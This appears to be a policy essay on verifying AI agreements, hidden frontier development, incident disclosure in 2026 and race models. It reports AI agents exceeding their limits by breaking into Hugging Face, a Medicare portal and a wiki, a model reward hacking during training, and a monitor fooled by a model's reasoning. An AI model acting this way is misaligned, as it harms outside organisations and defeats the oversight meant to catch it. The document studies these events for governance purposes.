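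Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had cut the communication this requires about a hundredfold, and warned that such methods undermine policies that rely on monitoring large data centres. Training this way still requires chips and power, which is why Parshall looks for electricity use.

An agreement that counts only training compute would also miss capability gains from using more compute when a model runs, even if every party obeyed it.

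Astral Codex Ten concludes that a deal between governments that do not trust each other can last a few decades at most, because training AI needs less and less hardware.

### Proposals for checking an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing undeclared chips, and checking that monitored chips are used within the rules. They compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Seven include inspections of data centres, seven include a register of chip locations, and six include satellite monitoring. Some would also require an authority's permission for large training runs. The proposals focus more on chips already under monitoring than on hidden ones, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as advanced AI requires smaller projects.

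The proposals differ greatly in what they would forbid. The draft agreement on superintelligence would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The draft would also move AI chips into monitored centres and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in mid-2025). A lower limit covers more of the dangerous work, but inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

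Plan A would place American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres and in the chip factories. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open the harder problem of how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

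### When one use looks like another

Whether governments accept such checks depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes dual-use technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look tells them more about things the agreement does not cover when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail most often when a technology has both low distinguishability and high integration.

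They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the Industrial Revolution. Several changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

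Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with missiles and space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but both countries launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. The Americans wanted inspections to tell them apart, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets did not. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Military and civilian biotechnology are much harder to tell apart, since the same fermenter can make vaccines or biological weapons, and the treaty banning those weapons has no inspectorate.

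The pattern fits the theory well, but only two of the 29 cases fall into the most promising category, and better relations after the Cuban missile crisis also helped the missile talks. Vaynman and Volpe coded the technologies themselves, using criteria they published.

Vaynman and Volpe left computer chips out of their main dataset because chips are not weapons. In a quick classification of technologies outside that dataset, they grouped semiconductors and high-performance computers with biotechnology, as widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They predict that attempts to control military AI will fail for this reason. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) agrees that the same chips can serve a climate model or a war plan, but considers compute more promising to monitor than data or algorithms.

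How easily a large AI project could be hidden depends largely on what an agreement forbids. If it forbade only military AI, inspectors would have to discover the purpose of each model, and AI would be about as hard to control as biotechnology. If it covered every training run above a certain size, inspectors would only need to measure the runs. Monitoring large data centres would then be more like monitoring missile silos, at least while large runs need large data centres. Under either rule, inspections would still risk exposing other secrets, because the same building may also contain a company's most valuable research and some of the government's secret work.

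### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley (2026) summarises their account in *Proving the Negative*, a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. The two sides can agree only if the access one needs is less than the most the other will tolerate.

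Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and would forbid undeclared ones. AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical office would compare those records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The agreement would aim to give each side warning of what the other was doing, and would not limit what anyone could build.

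Even this modest bargain requires both sides to want it. Daley assumes that neither side expects a small lead in AI to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would gain nothing by announcing its progress, however good the monitoring was.

Daley accepts that better monitoring can help, since satellites and sensors can replace some visits by inspectors, but argues that the same advances make spying easier. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. AI systems could combine harmless-looking records with hiring data and satellite pictures to work out a laboratory's schedule. The inspected country also has to consider what better systems might extract from the same records in ten years. Better tools can therefore make an agreement harder to reach if they reduce the access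 one side will tolerate by more than they reduce the access the other side needs.

Domestic politics can make it harder to agree on inspections. When a country restricts access for fear of spying, the other side is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The right number depended on how much risk each government would accept, so no instrument could determine it. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

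Daley proposes monitoring equipment that would show whether a country had complied while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected country could examine the equipment itself, and experts from both sides would test it before their governments took fixed positions. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Joint testing also takes time. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring methods for the later nuclear test ban.

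Daley adds that discovering a project after somebody has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. Parshall's inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding a hidden site within two years, but the training run might take no longer than that. At the same rate of inspection, their chance of finding the site in the first year, while there was still time to stop the run, would be a little under 80%.

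## How much AI development already happens out of public view?

Even at well-known companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which announce their new models to the press, outsiders see almost nothing of what those models do before release. In the summer of 2026, both companies searched their own records for signs that models had reached other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI's search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did.

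### Models that customers never use

AI development out of public view includes training, testing and internal deployment, in which a company's staff use a model for their own work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company's staff were using so many autonomous agents that the usual access controls and monitoring were inadequate. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but for most tests it ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests had finished.

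A rule that applies only at release may never cover a model used internally. A developer could use one model for six months to design a successor, then sell only the successor. The developer would never have to test the first model under a rule that requires testing before release, even if that model had done dangerous things in the meantime.

In a similar case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that two models were involved and that the main one was a research model OpenAI used only internally. A rule about releases would not have covered that model, and a rule about internal use would work only if the authority could learn that such use had begun.

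Models inside a company may also have fewer safeguards than the ones it sells. Testers measuring how well a model can hack often switch off the filters that would make it refuse. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during such tests. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this.

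### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

In the 2025 AI Futures Project essay on secrecy, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard of a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed. The essay gives no data for this. Kokotajlo expected companies to keep human-level AI secret for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, a shutdown and tougher competition. The secret would also be easier to keep, since a company whose AI did much of the research could tell fewer people.

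Of the 2026 cases, Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. Anthropic was already training it in February, when staff noticed that it was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks and discarded three days of training. The company announced the model in April but, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

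The finished Mythos Preview was therefore less than three months old when the public heard of it, just below Kokotajlo's range. Partly trained versions may already have outperformed every public model. Most people waited another two months or so to use anything comparable. Outsiders were also further behind than these dates suggest. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged from public evidence that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, although its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

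A small group in a private online forum reportedly got around the restriction on Mythos the day the model was announced and kept using it for weeks, though not for hacking. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report based on a source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. During those weeks, the group had direct access to the model that most governments' AI specialists lacked.

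Other unreleased models have become known through their results. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026) overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, with a proof from an internal Anthropic model. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on codes meant to resist quantum computers, with results from an internal model, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

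Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that found it, so these results are good evidence of what unreleased models can do. But a proof does not show how long the model had been able to produce it, or what else the model can do. Companies also have strong reasons to announce a proof of a famous theorem quickly, and less reason to announce that a model has become good at deceiving its testers.

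OpenAI mentioned another unreleased model in July because it had to explain a breach of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company describing it as "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, OpenAI might not have mentioned the model for months.

Outsiders can measure how long a capability was kept secret only after it becomes public. If one capability is revealed after two months and another has been secret for a year, the evidence includes only the first. The 2026 cases therefore show that some capabilities become public sooner than Kokotajlo guessed, but they don't show that this is typical.

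### AI that does AI research

AI research done by AI may matter more for the speed of progress than any other internal work, and companies have begun to publish figures on it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer's daily contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae covered the filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

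These figures measure different things. A model can write nearly all the code while people decide what to build, and a 45-fold increase in code does not imply an equal increase in progress. The 26% figure is closer to what outsiders want to know, but it depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The code figure deserves somewhat more trust because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in securities filings.

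Nobody outside the company can reproduce either number without its code and project records. An evaluator with special access could do better, but readers would still have to take much of its work on trust. In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw an unredacted internal review and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions it expected the company's argument to depend on, but could not publish the answers at the time.

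### When people learned about the 2026 incidents

The break-ins of 2026 give a rare chance to measure how long events inside a company stay out of public view. The delay has three parts: the time until the company notices, the time until it tells those affected, and the time until the public hears.

| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Those affected learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
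| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | May–July | Warning signs in May and June; significance understood in July | Date of OpenAI's notice unknown | 17 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents and a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before publication, according to staff | Unknown | By 7 September, from Reuters |
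| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, except one organisation not yet reached | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

OpenAI had several chances to catch the Hugging Face attack early. According to Sabin, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission around late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the same message board, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI later wiped the board, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

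Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the breach on 17 July, Australian time, without naming the AI responsible, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. Two days later, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI published preliminary findings on 21 July and a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

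On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis, longer than OpenAI's own 37-page technical report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of everything before and after that week, including the missed warnings in May and June.

In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a government statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, during a search it began after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI emailed the Australian government 29 days after that. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

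Australia also added delays. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and Information Age reports that the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the situation "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish investigating before it gave a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

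Anthropic disclosed its incidents much faster once it had looked for them. After OpenAI's July announcement, it examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within two days it had found three incidents involving three organisations, and it published them six days later. An error in the test setup had left internet access open, although Claude's instructions said there was none. The two organisations Anthropic reached before publishing had not noticed anything.

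The quick search missed a case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the four already known, though this conclusion relies on Claude to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

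Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It blamed its earlier mistake partly on wanting to publish quickly. An early account may be wrong, but the organisations Anthropic identified in July could start repairs weeks before it understood why its models had behaved as they did. Australia had no chance to start repairs while OpenAI was finishing its inquiry.

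In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real web forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents that month and rated two of them critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, put the company's published total at 19, most of them from May or June.

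### Did the companies hide these incidents or fail to notice them?

For most of the time shown in the table, the companies did not know about the incidents, so they were not hiding anything. Anthropic could not have reported the January incident in March. There were warning signs at OpenAI in May, but its engineers did not yet understand them.

OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia is harder to excuse. Its security team knew enough to record the breach, and the government, if told, could have started fixing the vulnerability. OpenAI chose to wait, even if it did so to be thorough.

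The German wiki case comes closest to concealment. OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over the site, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. That is good evidence that people inside the company knew, but it does not show who decided not to disclose it, or why.

A legal duty to report incidents could shorten the delay between discovery and reporting. In the Medicare case, even a rule requiring a report on the day of discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. That would have required better monitoring. Companies decide how much monitoring to pay for, so a failure to detect an incident can still result from a choice. Anthropic had chosen to check only samples of its test transcripts, and said afterwards that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal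 the problem sooner.

Noticing may also become harder. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, devoted its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the OpenAI case. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's 21 September release announcing the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It identifies three conditions for this: the system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. All three were present at OpenAI that summer.

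The panel says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, but it does not predict a severe loss of control. It draws an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity. It worries more that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done, and a company cannot report actions its agents have hidden from it.

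Anthropic's experience supports part of this concern. It found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but a new monitor it tested on the transcripts missed the worst incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects the ordinary remedy of holding companies liable. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue supports their view, because OpenAI's staff had a warning and could have stopped it. But the decision does not refute the panel, since a company can be careless with agents that are also hard to control. Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for being opaque.

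## Does knowing rivals' progress make an AI race safer?

If companies revealed more of their internal work, their rivals would learn from it too and might race harder, as Kokotajlo once feared. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument for this worry. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and concludes that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. But the paper's own formulas contain exceptions, and later models reverse the result under some conditions.

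### How the model works

In the model, *n* teams race to build an AI. Each team's capability, *x*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

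A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely makes up for a difference in skill if µ is 10 but always does if µ is 0.1.

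Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. The team also faces a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, no team gains by lowering its safety, and the risk is zero.

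If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care than weak ones because they expect to win anyway. If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. If the leader has safety level *s* and a capability advantage of Δ, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that careful without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

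Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the risk of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 0, if µ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ *en* − *e* + 1 |
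| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ *e* |

### Two examples with opposite answers

| What teams know | Two bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | Two milder rivals, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

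In the race between bitter rivals, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose complete safety, because cutting corners would improve their chances too little to justify the risk. Once each team knows its own capability, a weak team cuts corners. The more capable team still wins, and on average it chooses a safety level of two-thirds, which leaves a risk of one-third. When the teams also know each other's capability, the winner cuts corners whenever its lead is less than 1, as it is in three races out of four. Two highly capable teams would both be careful if each knew only its own capability, but both cut corners when they know the race is close.

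In the race between milder rivals, no team can be strong enough to feel secure. Even a team with the maximum capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only one-third if it doesn't know its rival's capability, and the winner's safety level averages two-ninths. When both capabilities are known, the leader is ahead by one-sixth on average, which lets it choose a safety level of one-third because the runner-up minds losing only half as much. The runner-up lets the leader win because it prefers a rival's success to a probable disaster.

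Armstrong and colleagues noticed that public information could be safer when µ and enmity (*e*) are both low. Comparing the formulas shows that this exception holds whenever µ is smaller than *e* and *e* is below 1. In that range, teams are safer if they know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for AI companies, so they can't decide whether to share this information from the model alone.

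Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both examples, but developers can't easily choose it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today, a company that tests every new model knows much more about its own capabilities.

The number of teams and the enmity between them matter more in the model than what rivals know. With five bitter rivals instead of two, the risk is about 67% whether or not they know one another's capabilities. With two teams and full information, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits. Such a promise would work like lower enmity, because the losers would also get a share.

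### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought this unrealistic for a new technology, where luck plays a part. Their 2023 paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (earlier titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), models two competing states. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and if *m* is 50, it wins 99% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

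Revealing capabilities now has two opposite effects. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are close. The second effect is strong only if a small lead is worth a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

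They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed they were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this. In the case of the satellite Sputnik, however, accurate information sped up the race. Its launch in 1957 publicly proved a small Soviet lead and made the United States speed up its own delayed programme. The missile example is weakened by what happened after American officials learned of their mistake in 1961. The country still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance explains only the beginning of the build-up.

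Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that confident forecasts of rapid progress are a sign that the race to build human-level AI is highly decisive. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that hype could make a race more dangerous. Companies now spend as if they were much more confident of rapid progress, as Anthropic's reported compute agreements of up to $517 billion suggest. If their confidence is justified, the argument for letting rivals see each other's capabilities is weaker than it was in 2023. But a small lead may not decide much if several companies can keep selling similar models.

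Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a team that is behind may still run dangerous tests. Each team then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care, and the risk rises whatever the teams know. This fits the break-ins of 2026 better than the original assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had won a race.

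### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in these models choose their safety levels once. Real companies can watch each other and change course, so a company may be willing to slow down if it can see that its rival has done the same.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. As long as either firm continues, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes past a certain point. The firm that stops first knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep advancing until disaster strikes.

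Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help when the firms distrust each other. In one example from the model, if one unit of time is a year, a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, and each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If it takes more than about 28 months on average to learn that a rival has stopped, the firms can still both stop at the start, though they may also race forever. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, although only when trust is very low.

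In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had called for slower progress, Fudenberg and Koh published a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In this model, the firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no risk as long as the most advanced AI system stays within what safety research can handle. The firms can keep to that pace if each expects the other to start racing when it discovers cheating.

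Secret internal models weaken this threat. Suppose safety research supports half the maximum speed of development, and a company can hide a new model for six months. A company that cheats gains three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that the length of the delay matters only when the danger is moderate, in which case companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short. If the danger is low, they will not keep to a safe pace even if they can see each other's progress immediately. If the danger is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous to be profitable.

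Openness makes restraint possible in this model but does not guarantee it, since two firms that expect each other to race may still do so however short the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. But for the threat to work, the evaluators would have to tell rivals how far the company had got, which is a different job from checking whether its models are safe.

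All these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race and found that those who fell behind took more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a company can move forward each round either 1 step safely, at a cost, or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe steps raise the chance that the winner suffers a setback at the end. The experiment casts some doubt on the idea that competitors relax when they learn they are behind. The evidence is limited, however, because the researchers found the pattern in exploratory analyses, and recklessness in the game endangered only the reckless player.

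### What rivals know and what overseers know

In the 2013 model, information always means the teams' knowledge of capabilities. Nobody outside the race learns anything or can influence it. The public cannot stop buying from a careless team, staff cannot resign, and no government can fine it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study one outside influence, the press.

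The model also has no enforceable agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but they do not model how. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) considers two states that can each race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Whether it does depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and how uncertain its development is.

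The model also leaves out shared safety research. It assumes that each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. But if one company published an easy way to prevent dangerous behaviour, its rivals could become safer without falling behind. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader for a similar reason. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

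The 2013 model has no regulator. If an authority could enforce a safety level of at least 0.8 in the race between milder rivals, the risk would be at most 20% whatever the teams knew about each other, compared with 50% to 78% without the rule. The authority would need evidence about each team's safety level to enforce the rule, but it would not have to tell either team about the other's capability.

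Whether rivals' knowledge makes a race safer is therefore a separate question from whether public oversight does. If Heron's developer shows its unpublished test scores to a government evaluator, its competitors may learn nothing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games in which people played out an AI race, similarly suggests that compulsory transparency could be critical even if only government officials receive the information. That arrangement depends on good security, because players in every game stole model weights or research secrets.

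Public oversight lets rivals read whatever the public reads, so the content of a disclosure matters as well as its audience. Heron's developer could report that its monitoring missed a quarter of the rule-breaking in a test, or that an agent escaped through a badly configured network. These reports would provide safety evidence but reveal little about how advanced Heron is. Publishing Heron's scores on research tasks would reveal its capability. Some disclosures do both, such as a warning that Heron can find serious flaws in widely used software.

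### When a safety warning reveals progress

Anthropic gave a warning of this kind when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company told software makers that they had flaws to fix, which also told competitors that it had a model able to find them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman described the presentation as "fear-based marketing".

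Ding models a company that has verified evidence of a danger and can publish it or stay silent. The warning contains no direct information about capability, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take it as a sign of progress and speed up. Companies with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Because the rival knows this, it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than the same finding would be if publication were mandatory.

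A government might want to reward companies for giving warnings. Ding's numerical example shows what could follow:

| Arrangement | Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, no reward | 11% | −0.020 |
| Public warnings, best reward | 38% | −0.039 |
| Public warnings, larger reward | 61% | −0.024 |
| Public warnings, very large reward | 100% | +0.077 |
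| Larger reward, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if companies aren't rewarded for giving them. A company then gains from a warning only because it makes an accident less likely, so it issues one only when it expects that benefit to outweigh the harm from a faster race. Rewards can lead to more warnings, but a large enough reward makes companies issue them even when the faster race adds more risk than the warning removes.

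The confidential channel lets a company alert the people who can fix the problem without alerting its rival. Some advanced companies use it instead of staying silent, while others still warn the public. The rival then speeds up much less often after a public warning, and risk falls by more than six times as much.

Ding chose these numbers for illustration. Even the largest change is small compared with the example's starting risk of 3.6%, so the numbers show the direction of each effect better than its size. Ding also assumes that a warning can be separated from direct evidence of capability, but Anthropic published performance results alongside its warning in April.

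Ding notes that public records cannot show whether that announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress in general. By its own account, it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The news came through rumours rather than a safety disclosure, so a company that withholds its safety evidence may still fail to hide its progress from rivals.

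## What does secrecy change for safety, misuse and power?

Secrecy can keep the public, independent scientists and most officials uninformed about a company's progress, even when rivals learn of it through rumours or spies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks developing human-level AI this way would be disastrous.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In a 2025 AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo forecasts that somebody may well build human-level AI before 2030. He expects the developer's leaders to keep it secret for some months while they use it to automate their research and build more capable systems. Only a few research teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the newest system could do. He allows that secrecy might fail if the training were conspicuous, for example if the system had to learn from millions of customers.

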